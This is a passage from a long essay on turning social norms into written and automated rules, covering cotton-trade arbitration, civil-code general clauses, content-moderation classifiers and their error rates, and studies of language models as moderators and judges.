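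Striking down an official rule doesn't necessarily change what people do. Van Niekerk argued that abolishing the male-heir rule would be a "theoretical exercise" that widened the gap between official and living law. One of the judges in *Bhe* had wanted to adapt the rule instead. But living custom can be as unfair to women as anything the colonial officials recorded, so deferring to it would not by itself have protected the girls in Khayelitsha.

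### Merchants who want two sets of norms

Some people want a gap between the written norm and the practice, though so far it has looked like a defect. The American legal scholar Lisa Bernstein studied trades that run their own courts. In *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001), she found that cotton merchants and mills had almost entirely left the public legal system. They wrote contracts under the trade's own rules and took disputes to arbitrators from the trade.

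Mills that answered Bernstein's survey said they tried to settle disputes between themselves before going to arbitration. One wrote that a mill would take a merchant to arbitration only for something like extremely poor performance or cotton that never arrived. Many of the disputes that reached the trade's appeal board were between parties who did not intend to deal with each other again.

Bernstein had already found among grain and feed traders that merchants follow one set of norms to keep a relationship going and want another set applied when it ends. Suppose a merchant delivers cotton two days late, and the mill doesn't take the $2,000 deduction the contract allows. Later the mill pays ten days late, and the merchant doesn't mention interest. Each can be generous because both know that neither has given up the right to insist on the contract. If they fall out for good, both may want an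 arbitrator who will enforce the contract as written.

The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every American state, instructs courts to read contracts in the light of trade custom. Its chief drafter, Karl Llewellyn, wanted commercial law to grow out of practice, much as Savigny had. But a judge who looks at how merchants behave will mostly see the friendly norms, and will then apply them to two parties who have fallen out. A mill that learns this has a reason to deduct the $2,000 next time, in case a court treats its patience as giving the merchant a legal right, so writing the custom into law could destroy it.

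A program that inferred the terms from past dealings would make the same mistake, turning the mill's patience into an obligation. One that enforced the contract automatically would make the opposite mistake. It would charge the merchant $2,000 in March and the mill interest in June, without giving either the chance to let the other off. The cotton trade's strict rules do little damage to its everyday courtesy because they apply only when someone invokes them.

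The argument depends on the parties being roughly equal. Johnston's *Should the Law Ignore Commercial Norms?* describes Bernstein's research on trades from diamonds to grain and feed, where a dealer who behaves badly can lose his reputation and customers. A benefit claimant cannot switch to another welfare agency. If the official rule is harsh but the agency's staff are usually kind, her treatment depends on the mood of whoever answers the phone.

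### Codes with open clauses

The best evidence that a norm can keep developing after it is written down comes from Europe's civil codes. The French code of 1804 includes a clause making people responsible for damage caused by things in their keeping. Its drafters probably meant the clause only as an introduction to the rules on animals and collapsing buildings that follow. In 1896 France's highest court used it to hold a tugboat's owner liable when the boiler exploded and killed a man, and in 1930 the court applied it to the case of a girl hit by a truck. Until Parliament passed a special law on compensation for road accidents in 1985, French courts dealt with such accidents largely through the 1804 clause.

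Germany's code requires people to perform their contracts in good faith, taking customary practice into account. After the mortgage case of 1923, courts developed a general doctrine allowing them to adjust a contract if the circumstances it rested on had collapsed. In the 1950s they also began using good faith to strike out unfair small print. Parliament later turned both lines of cases into detailed rules, with a statute on small print in 1976 and a provision on collapsed circumstances in 2002. The open clause let judges deal with new problems case by case, and parliament had decades of decisions to work from when it wrote the rules.

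Judges can also use open clauses to adapt the law to a bad regime. In 1933 the German jurist Justus Wilhelm Hedemann published a warning about lawyers' "flight into general clauses". Over the following years German judges read Nazi ideology into phrases such as "good faith" and "good morals", and used them to deny Jewish tenants and employees rights that the code's text still gave them. Exact rules would have been harder to reinterpret, though the government had the power to change such rules and often did.

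### An open clause in a program

A program can easily include such a clause. In Catala's terms, the ordinary result would be a default, with an exception for cases where an authorized person has found that result contrary to good faith. The finding is a true-or-false input that a person supplies, as with the phrases the Australian coders marked with an asterisk. The code therefore doesn't need to define good faith, or to change when people's idea of it does.

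The court process around the clause is harder to reproduce. In court, either party can invoke good faith in any case, even one that looks routine to everyone else. If only the software or a busy official can send a case for review, the exception will cover only the kinds of trouble that somebody predicted. Baseball's challenge is a good model here because the player hurt by the call can use it, he loses nothing if he is right, and the correction takes effect before the next pitch. But in baseball the player appeals a person's call to a machine, whose decision is final. An open clause needs an appeal from the machine to a person, and no camera can settle in 15 seconds whether a result is unfair.

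Reviewing these cases would take substantial but not absurd amounts of staff time. If an agency decides a million claims a month and one claimant in 200 invokes the clause, it has 5,000 cases to review. British officials estimated that correcting a Universal Credit award by hand takes an hour and a half. At that rate, the reviews would take 7,500 hours a month, or about 50 full-time staff. A fair hearing would often take longer. The agency may be tempted to make the clause hard to find, much as Hildebrandt feared that legislators would restrict appeals.

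The reviewers' decisions, like the library's canceled suspensions, have to feed back into the program. An agency could publish each exception without the claimant's name and require its programmers to respond when the same exception recurs.

A rule can also stay current by referring to a practice instead of copying it. South Africa's Recognition of Customary Marriages Act recognizes marriages that follow customary law, which it defines as the customs and usages traditionally observed among the country's indigenous African peoples, and leaves courts to determine what those customs are. A computer can follow such a reference only if it leads to data. For example, traffic engineers in the United States have long set speed limits near the speed that 85% of drivers stay under, and a program could update such a limit every year without anyone's judgment.

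The library could do the same and reset its alarm each January to the level that 85% of the past year's conversations stayed below. The limit would then follow what readers do, which is not always what they think is right. A few loud groups could push it up, and people who had stopped coming because of the noise would have no influence on it. A librarian who noticed their empty seats could decide to be stricter.

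## Content moderation: community norms turned into filters

A social network sets one limit for billions of people who have never agreed on what is indecent or insulting. Its rule against nudity began as reviewers' gut feeling, then became a written test, a classifier and, by 2026, instructions to a language model.

### From indecency to nipples

Facebook's first reviewers had about a page of instructions. According to Kate Klonick's *The New Governors* (2018), a history of how platforms came to police speech, the page listed a few things to delete, such as pictures of naked people, and told reviewers to take down anything else that made them feel bad. That could work for a small team in one office, but not for thousands of reviewers on several continents, who might disagree about whether a beach photo is indecent. The company wanted any two reviewers to give the same answer, so it had them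 judge content by what they could see in it instead of how it made them feel.

By 2020 the rule banned images of nude adults and counted "uncovered female nipples" as nudity. The company's main reason was that some users might be sensitive to such images. A visible nipple is about as rough a proxy for indecency as the decibel was for disturbance. A leering photo of a woman in a bikini can pass, while a photo that teaches women to check their breasts for lumps fails unless someone has written an exception. The company wrote several exceptions, including for mastectomy scars and breast cancer awareness.

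So the norm had lost a good deal before any computer applied it. The people who wrote the test also chose to treat women's bodies differently from men's.

Reviewers can apply the exceptions by reading the caption. A classifier, trained on pictures that people have labeled, gives each new picture a score. The company chooses the score at which software acts. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), the classifier can leave a post up, take it down or send it to a person.

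### The breast cancer posts

Facebook, now called Meta, set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. One of the Board's earliest cases, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, concerned an Instagram user in Brazil who posted a pink image in October 2020 for the annual breast cancer campaign. The image contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with visible nipples. A classifier removed the post. It had failed to recognize the words "Breast Cancer," which appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image.

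Facebook agreed that its rules allowed the post, though it noticed the mistake only after the Board took the case. It restored the image in December, after the October campaign had ended. The company also argued that the Board should consider only the outcome, not whether a person or a machine had produced it. The Board refused. It reasoned that when software alone removes posts, the policies are "essentially embedded into code" and enforce themselves, which is close to what Hildebrandt says about automated law. The method also matters because a classifier that doesn't recognize the Portuguese for "breast cancer" will repeat its mistake throughout October, when people post the most pictures of this kind.

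In July 2021, Meta began using a version of the software that was better at finding references to breast cancer in text. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. Meta set the software to refer posts to a person when the exception might apply, much as the Australian coders did with their asterisks, and did not try to encode the exception completely.

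The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers 15 more wrongly removed posts, from October and November 2024, by users in eleven countries. Some contained drawings of symptoms and urged readers to examine themselves, and others showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos. Meta restored all 15 once the Board asked about them. It had turned down the Board's earlier recommendation to guarantee human review of appeals against automated nudity decisions, saying that reviewers already handled most of these appeals when they had the capacity. In the Board's view, Meta had also failed to act on a recommendation to regularly check a random sample of automated removals. Such a sample could show how common the mistake is, which can't be estimated from 15 posts whose users pursued their cases as far as the Board.

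### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a network receives a million photos, of which 1,000 break the nudity rule. That proportion is realistic, since Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08%. The classifier scores each photo from 0 to 1, and the network has to decide how high a score justifies removal. The figures below are made up.

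| Score needed for removal | Violations removed | Violations missed | Permitted photos removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 200 | 999 | 56% |
| 0.97 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 9% |

At the lowest threshold, the classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly removes only 1% of the permitted photos. But there are 999,000 permitted photos, so it wrongly removes about ten times as many photos as it correctly removes. The share of removals that are correct, called precision, is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of photos that break the rule, *r* is the share of violations the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of permitted photos it wrongly removes. When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* can make most removals wrong. If half the photos broke the rule, only about 1% of the same classifier's removals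 at the same threshold would be wrong, so a test on an evenly mixed set of photos can make a filter look far better than it will be in use.

Real posts show the same effect. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labeled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and gave them to several AI models along with Bluesky's policy. On posts that Bluesky had already flagged, most of which did break the rules, 87% to 88% of the models' flags were correct. On randomly chosen posts, the figure was between 31% and 55%. Bluesky's own system flagged cautiously, with no false flags in the random sample, but it missed 88% of the violations. Only 27 of the 1,000 random posts were violations, so the percentages for that sample are rough.

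Raising a classifier's threshold shifts harm from people whose posts are wrongly removed to people who see, or appear in, the posts that stay up, without making the classifier any better at telling pictures apart. Which group should bear the harm depends on the rule. The Oversight Board accepts fast automatic removal for images of child abuse, where a miss does immediate and irreparable harm, but objects to it for consensual adult nudity.

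A low average error rate can also hide a high one for a small group. Suppose 200 of the million photos concern breast cancer, and 40 of the 50 wrongful removals in the table's last row fall on them. The network can truthfully report that it removed only one permitted photo in 20,000, even though it removed one in five of the photos from people in the campaign.

### Whose speech gets flagged

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined several widely used collections of tweets that people had labeled for training classifiers. Tweets with features of African American English were more likely to have a label such as "offensive". Classifiers trained on these collections learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author self-identified as African American.

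The bias began with the labelers, who saw isolated tweets and often mistook friendly talk between Black users for abuse. In an experiment, Sap and colleagues told some labelers that a tweet was probably in African American English, and those labelers were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Human reviewers who were told nothing about dialect would have had much the same problem, but their mistakes would have varied from one reviewer to another, whereas the classifier applied the labelers' shared misreading consistently.

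Newer systems still do badly on a related task. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight AI systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that the targeted groups also use among themselves. Members of those groups had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement between the systems and the community ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system scored below zero. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

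The comparison is harsher than everyday moderation because the human judges were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, which a moderator often can't know. The systems were also more than two years old by the time of the audit, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. Still, about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than nearly all of the systems.

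### Algospeak

Users who expect a filter to misclassify their posts change their words. On TikTok people write "unalive" for "kill" or "le$bean" for "lesbian", a practice known as algospeak. For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators who did this. The creators tried to work out how the software would classify a video, then chose spellings meant to get past it and still let their audience find them. Many thought the moderation was random or biased against marginalized groups, and saw algospeak as a way around an unfair rule.

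People also use misspellings to get around rules that have a good purpose. After Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders, users invented misspelled versions, then increasingly elaborate ones. In *#thyghgapp*, named after one of the misspellings, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) found that posts under the new tags attracted more participation and contained more talk of self-harm than those under the originals.

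This is capture in Agre's sense only if the filter changes what people do beyond how they spell words. Some words do spread to places without filters. The linguist Adam Aleksic reports in *Algospeak* (2025) that children now use "unalive" in schoolwork. But using a new euphemism for death hardly amounts to a new attitude towards it, and English already had many such euphemisms.

Studies of whether filters change people's conduct give mixed results. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) bases its conclusion on two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a network for neighbors. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) compares Facebook comments that scored just above and just below the thresholds for moderation. These comments were practically alike, but the software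 acted much more often on those above, so later differences between the people who wrote them were probably due to the moderation. People whose comments the software deleted broke the rules less often afterwards and soon went back to commenting as usual. Hiding comments had little effect. Deletion, at least, seems able to teach people a norm, and it will do so equally well when the software enforces a mistaken version of the norm.

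### Local norms on Reddit

Reddit is made up of forums, called subreddits, which volunteers moderate under their own rules, so one platform can hold many norms at once. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) gathered 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits had removed over ten months. They trained a separate classifier on each subreddit's removals, then ran every classifier on comments removed from other subreddits. A comment that nearly all the classifiers would have removed broke a norm that held across most of the site, while a comment that only one or a few would have removed broke a local norm.

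They found norms of both kinds, and others that groups of similar subreddits shared. Racist and homophobic abuse was unwelcome almost everywhere, while some other comments were unacceptable in only one subreddit. On r/AskHistorians, for example, moderators delete short answers and jokes that most forums would welcome, because readers go there for long, sourced explanations. A single site-wide filter would either miss these comments or impose r/AskHistorians' standards on everyone.

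Removed comments are evidence of what moderators dislike, which may differ from what members dislike. One of the site-wide norms was against abusing or criticizing moderators.

Many subreddits enforce their rules with AutoModerator, a program that applies conditions the moderators write, such as "hold any post from an account less than a day old". Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) interviewed 16 moderators of five large subreddits for *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*. The program saved them much work and spared them some of the nastiest posts. It also made mistakes, because it matches patterns of letters and can't distinguish an insult from a quotation of one. Moderators had to keep checking what it had caught and adjusting the conditions.

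AutoModerator is a much simpler program than Meta's classifiers, yet it probably distorts local norms less, because the people who write its conditions read the forum every day and can change a bad one within minutes. But few volunteers know how to write the more complicated patterns, so those who do gain influence over the rest. Moderators also tend to keep the conditions secret so that trolls can't evade them, which means honest newcomers learn them only by being penalized for breaking them.

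### Wikipedia's newcomers

The best-known warning about automated norms in a volunteer community also concerns newcomers. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia grew very quickly until 2007 and then began to fall. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) asked whether the newcomers had become worse. They read the early edits of a sample of new editors from different years and found that the share who were trying to help had held fairly steady. But the community was rejecting more of these well-meaning newcomers' edits, and fewer of them stayed.

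To cope with vandalism, Wikipedia editors had built bots and semi-automated tools such as Huggle, which queues suspicious edits so that an experienced editor can undo one and send a standard warning with a click. Suppose a retired nurse added a correct sentence about wound care without a source. In 2004 another editor might have found her a source, but a few years later she was more likely to get a standard warning within a minute. Halfaker and colleagues found that newcomers whose early work was rejected were less likely to stay, and that editors who used the tools were less likely to reply when a newcomer tried to discuss a rejection. The community also increasingly rejected changes to Wikipedia's written policies, especially those proposed by newer editors.

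The study is good evidence that rejection drives people away, but weaker evidence about how much of the decline the tools caused. In *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline"*, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) repeated much of the analysis on 740 smaller wikis. These wikis had nothing like Wikipedia's set of tools, yet they too tended to grow, reject more newcomers and then shrink. An established group may close itself off even without such software, though the software presumably sped up the process on Wikipedia.

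The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia stopped falling in the mid-2010s, although the bots stayed. Volunteers had set up the Teahouse, a page where experienced editors answer beginners' questions. Morgan and Halfaker (2018) invited randomly chosen newcomers to it and found that they were more likely to keep editing than those who weren't invited.

A later study found that the tools made moderation fairer. Wikipedia's patrollers had long treated edits from people without accounts as suspect. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) studied a system that highlights edits above a certain risk score, again comparing edits just above and just below the threshold. A flag made patrollers more likely to undo an edit, and the increase was largest for established editors, whose bad edits patrollers had been overlooking. The software only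 flagged edits, leaving a person to decide whether to undo them, and fewer of the reversals of flagged edits were later undone.

### Meta removes less

In January 2025 Meta said it would stop scanning for what it called "less severe policy violations" and rely mainly on users to report them. It would focus its automated systems on material such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, InnovationAus reports. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that moderation had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but he gave no error rates.

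Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) records a drop of more than 75% in moderation mistakes in the United States. Removals also fell, by as much as half in areas such as hateful content and bullying, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. A company that removes half as many posts will make about half as many wrongful removals even if its judgment doesn't improve, so part of the drop in mistakes comes from removing fewer posts.

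Based on the table above, misses should have risen. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes the changes as small. Bullying and harassment on Facebook went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content went from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, an increase of between 29% and 50% on a low base. Meta attributed the second increase partly to a rise in such posts and partly to its work on reducing mistakes. Social Media Today points out that by the second quarter Meta was also finding less of the bullying before users reported it, which leaves more of the reporting to the people being bullied.

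These figures can't show whether the trade was a good one, because Meta also loosened some of its rules in the same month, for example by allowing users to call gay people mentally ill. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, so the measured amount of hateful content could have stayed level while content that the old rules would have banned increased.

Later that year, Meta began publishing a global figure for precision, the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of the "hundreds of billions" of posts and comments from that quarter. If the total was 200 billion, Meta could still have wrongly removed up to 200 million.

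### The policy as a prompt

Until recently, a platform that wanted to change an automated rule had to write new guidance, pay people to label thousands of examples and retrain the classifier. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter process, in which the platform gives a language model the policy and a post and asks whether the post breaks the policy. The platform can then make an exception for breast cancer by adding a sentence to the policy.

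This returns the norm to prose, makes it much easier to revise, and lets the software use far more of the policy. Majumdar and colleagues count about 26,000 words in Meta's policy, more than any reviewer can keep in mind. When they gave the models Bluesky's detailed rules and exceptions as well as its short definitions, the models flagged roughly half as many random posts and came closer to the human labels. In one respect, these models avoid the usual complaint about encoding, that it strips a norm of its qualifications.

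The wording of a policy can affect the verdict even when the meaning stays the same. Palla and colleagues tested this on 2,115 playlist requests from a music service, using the small model GPT-4o-mini. A version of the policy with altered punctuation and a more concise version were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but they produced different verdicts on some of the same requests. Average accuracy doesn't show these differences, and users whose requests were refused would not know that punctuation might have been the reason.

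The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that rewording the instructions cut the false alarm rate of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 97% to 49% on one benchmark, while Gemma-2-9B's rate only moved from 34% to 35%. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" lowered Gemma's rate to 14%.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran the most careful test, though on models that judge the conduct of AI agents, not people's posts. Three annotators first confirmed that each reworded policy meant the same as the original. The researchers also ran the identical policy several times to measure how often verdicts changed by chance. Equivalent rewordings changed up to 9.1% of the verdicts of four inexpensive models beyond that chance level. Gathering the exceptions at the front of the policy had the largest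 effect on most of these models. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no change beyond chance. When the researchers deliberately made the policy more lenient, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all toward leniency, so the verdicts clearly depended on the policy's content.

Stronger models therefore seem to be solving the problem of wording, but they cost more, and a platform with billions of posts has a reason to use cheaper ones. Majumdar and colleagues found that 95% to 96% of verdicts stayed the same however much of the policy they supplied. At that rate, varying the amount of policy supplied would still change 40,000 to 50,000 verdicts in a million posts.

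An exception written into a prompt may also affect cases its author didn't intend. Chance and Chang added to one model's policy a statement that reclaimed slurs are not a violation. The model's score improved more than any other system's, but the exception worked largely like a higher threshold, because the model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.06 for derogatory uses as well as by 0.13 for reclaimed ones.

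Some researchers would rather guide the model with past decisions than with written rules. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes storing precedents and changing their labels when the policy changes. Majumdar and colleagues, who compare the two methods to common law and civil law, found them about equally accurate on random posts. Using past decisions as examples took roughly three times as long and cost three times as much with the most advanced models.

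Palla and colleagues worry most that if models handle crisp, structured rules best, policy teams may start to prefer them even for satire or local slang, where such rules fit badly. They present this as a risk and do not measure it.

### The reviewers being replaced

Anyone who objects to automated filtering has to say who would review the posts instead. Reading 200 billion posts in a quarter would take more than a million reviewers, each spending ten seconds per post, eight hours a day, for 60 working days. Without automation, Meta could review only what users report, and some victims of the worst material, such as abused children, cannot report it.

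The work also injures the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators, some of whom had developed post-traumatic stress disorder from watching killings and child abuse. In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, which discusses Meta's newest changes, Heer (2026) calls moderation a no-win situation, in which people object both to the trauma of human reviewers and to unaccountable machines. Heer blames the company's decision to grow so large.

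Human reviewers don't apply a steady standard either. Meta estimates how much nudity is on Instagram by having people label a sample of posts, using a written definition refined over more than a decade. In late 2025 the estimate rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organized their work, so the photos themselves may have been no different.

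In March 2026 Meta announced that language models would take over much of this work and that it would use fewer outside moderators. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the reviewing for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. It also credits them with cutting the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while about 91% of all removals there were correct. If so, the models did better than a change of threshold could, since they caught more without noticeably increasing wrongful removals. However, Meta also said in March that it would start using AI to measure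 prevalence, so some of the fall may come from the new way of counting.

Employees describe the change differently. In November they told the Guardian that the systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and took down posts they should have left alone, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Both accounts could be true, because easy posts and the largest languages dominate an average over all posts. Heer quotes a passage from the Guardian's article in which one employee also described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or even two-thirds of their staff. As with MiDAS, the staff losses make it hard to tell how much of the trouble comes from the software.

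The loss of staff matters most after a mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who lose a Facebook or Instagram account in error can often appeal only to more AI. A second model may catch the first one's mistake, but if both misread a community's slang in the same way, the appeal will confirm the error. One employee told the Guardian that even users who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach a person who can help.

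## Whether language models that read norms as prose avoid the loss

The library's alarm went wrong mainly because someone had to set the noise limit in advance. The poverty line in the bankruptcy tools had the same defect. A language model that reads "be quiet, out of consideration for other readers" needs no threshold. If it judges roughly as a good librarian would, the library gets a standard that allows a man to shout for help and is the same at five o'clock as at nine. Platforms already moderate some posts this way. On the optimistic view, the choice between a rigid machine and an unpredictable person is disappearing.

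### Learning norms from conduct

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) give the fullest theory of this view in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They start from a problem that AI safety researchers posed in 2016, which is how to get a cleaning robot to throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone. At the time, researchers assumed that a designer would have to write a formula to score the robot's results, and nobody knew how to write down all the common sense needed to follow the instruction "clean the room". Leibo and colleagues argue that this is no longer the difficulty, because a model trained on human writing has already learned that people want their phones back and don't want their wrappers, so the designer can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

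Their theory divides norms into explicit ones, which people can state as rules, and implicit, or tacit, ones. They suggest that people follow norms largely by completing patterns. A guest at a funeral does what fits the occasion, much as a language model continues a text with words that fit what came before. A pattern of behavior counts as a norm when people in the community conventionally approve of it or disapprove of departures from it. Someone learning norms this way needs many examples but doesn't need a list of conditions.

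Language models answer Oakeshott's objection better than any earlier form of executable norm, because training on millions of human exchanges is closer to an apprenticeship than to a recipe book. But a language model learns mostly from what people have written, not from watching someone work as an apprentice does. People write at length about quarrels and insults but hardly ever about how far they stood from a stranger in an elevator, so the norms that are hardest to state may also be the least written about.

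Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who co-wrote the paper on legible norms, agrees that norms come from how groups react to conduct, but she is less optimistic about what this means for language models. In an interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, she describes human values as an equilibrium that a group's members maintain through their dealings with each other. A bus passenger who sees that nobody gives up a seat for a pregnant woman, and sees whether anyone minds, is learning the current state of the norm. A model used for answering questions and writing summaries gets no such information. Hadfield wants models to be able to consult people, or to assemble "a little jury", when they are unsure.

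In one experiment, Hadfield and her colleagues showed people pictures of clothing. They asked one group whether an outfit had short sleeves and another group whether it broke a rule against short sleeves. People were generally less likely to find a violation than to find short sleeves. A developer who trains a classifier on the first group's answers and then bans whatever it labels "short sleeves" will therefore enforce the rule more strictly than people would. A language model may do better because it has read many arguments about whether somebody really broke a rule, but the experiment did not test that.

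Hadfield's point about equilibrium is also relevant to whether the norm can still change. If students start coming to the library mainly to work together, a model trained two years earlier will have no data on the change. The staff can add recent decisions to its instructions, which is much easier than rewriting a program, but somebody still has to notice the change and choose which decisions to add.

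### What the developers write down

AI companies write norms for their own models, mostly in ordinary prose. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says the company generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. Its example of a bad rule is to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject. Anthropic fears that a model trained to do this even when it doesn't help the person might learn more broadly to put protecting itself before the person it is talking to. Savigny and Hildebrandt had earlier objected that rigid rules would misjudge cases nobody had foreseen. If Anthropic is right, training on such a rule could also worsen a model's conduct in cases the rule doesn't cover.

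The same document contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone build a weapon that could cause mass casualties, however good the argument for it seems. This division resembles Hart's, since few circumstances would change anyone's mind about the weapon, but how to respond to someone who is grieving depends on nearly every detail.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on structure. Its chain of command determines whose instructions prevail when OpenAI, the user and a business that uses the model want different things. A user can change the default tone by asking, but nobody can lift the ban on sexual content involving minors. The Model Spec still leaves a good deal to judgment, since the model is supposed to consider the purpose of an instruction as well as its wording. It also includes sample conversations with better and worse replies, which work rather like precedents.

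Suppose a man tells a company's cooking assistant that his wife has left and he can't be bothered to eat. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model has to judge whether mentioning a counselor would help him or sound like a brush-off. If he says he has swallowed all his pills, the model has almost nothing to judge, because it must point him to emergency help even if the company has told it to stick to recipes.

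Hadfield objects to the whole approach. She thinks a constitution makes sense only as part of a process in which a community keeps arguing about what it requires and courts settle the arguments. Anthropic has revised its document, but the man with the cooking assistant has no court where he can argue that the model misread it.

### Models in the judge's chair

The best-known experiment on whether language models can balance a rule against the circumstances is *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025). It gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The original researchers had varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The judges responded to the sympathetic portrayal and paid little attention to precedent.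 GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had done in the original experiment.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model act more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to take sympathy into account. The model mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. This account comes from *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited.

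They suspect that the judges' departures from the law reflect experience that students and GPT-4o lack. That is possible, but a defendant whom nobody likes would have good reason to prefer GPT-4o, just as readers with unfamiliar accents might prefer the alarm. The sample of judges is also small, with 31 spread over four versions of the case, or about eight for each.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger test, with six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the rules against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Models asked to predict a judge's decision were somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid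 than people.

So these models could readily depart from rules, but they lacked a judge's ability to bend a rule for a hard case without dropping it. This gives great power to whoever writes the prompt. An agency that tells its model to "apply the regulations fairly" may get one of two very different systems, depending on whether the model gives more weight to "regulations" or "fairly".

The models' strength was consistency, and Katz and Zamir found much less noise in the models' answers than in people's. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described another experiment, in which judges and models decided which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models made no mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

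The models in *Judge AI* and in Katz and Zamir's study were well behind the best ones by late 2026. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment and two bad alternatives. One applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and the other reasoned from the story of the case and relied on legal grounds that the record didn't support. The researchers gave the models the evidence, the candidate statutes and comparable precedents, then checked which of the three judgments each model's outcome was closest to.

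| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to rigid application | Closest to unsupported grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model | 70 | 19 | 39 |

Each model decided 128 cases. The four commercial models made 53 errors in total, and 39 of those decisions were too rigid. The old tendency toward rigidity persists, but in a small share of cases. The smaller model usually erred in the opposite direction, which matters to any agency that plans to run a cheap model on its own machines.

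Unlike *Judge AI*, the study by Tu and colleagues didn't vary the defendant's character while holding everything else fixed. A model could match the court in most cases because most cases are ordinary. Some of the models may also have been trained on reports of these cases, although the researchers changed the names. Even so, GPT-5.6's 120 cases are evidence against the claim that language models can only recite the statute.

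### How long is a reasonable time?

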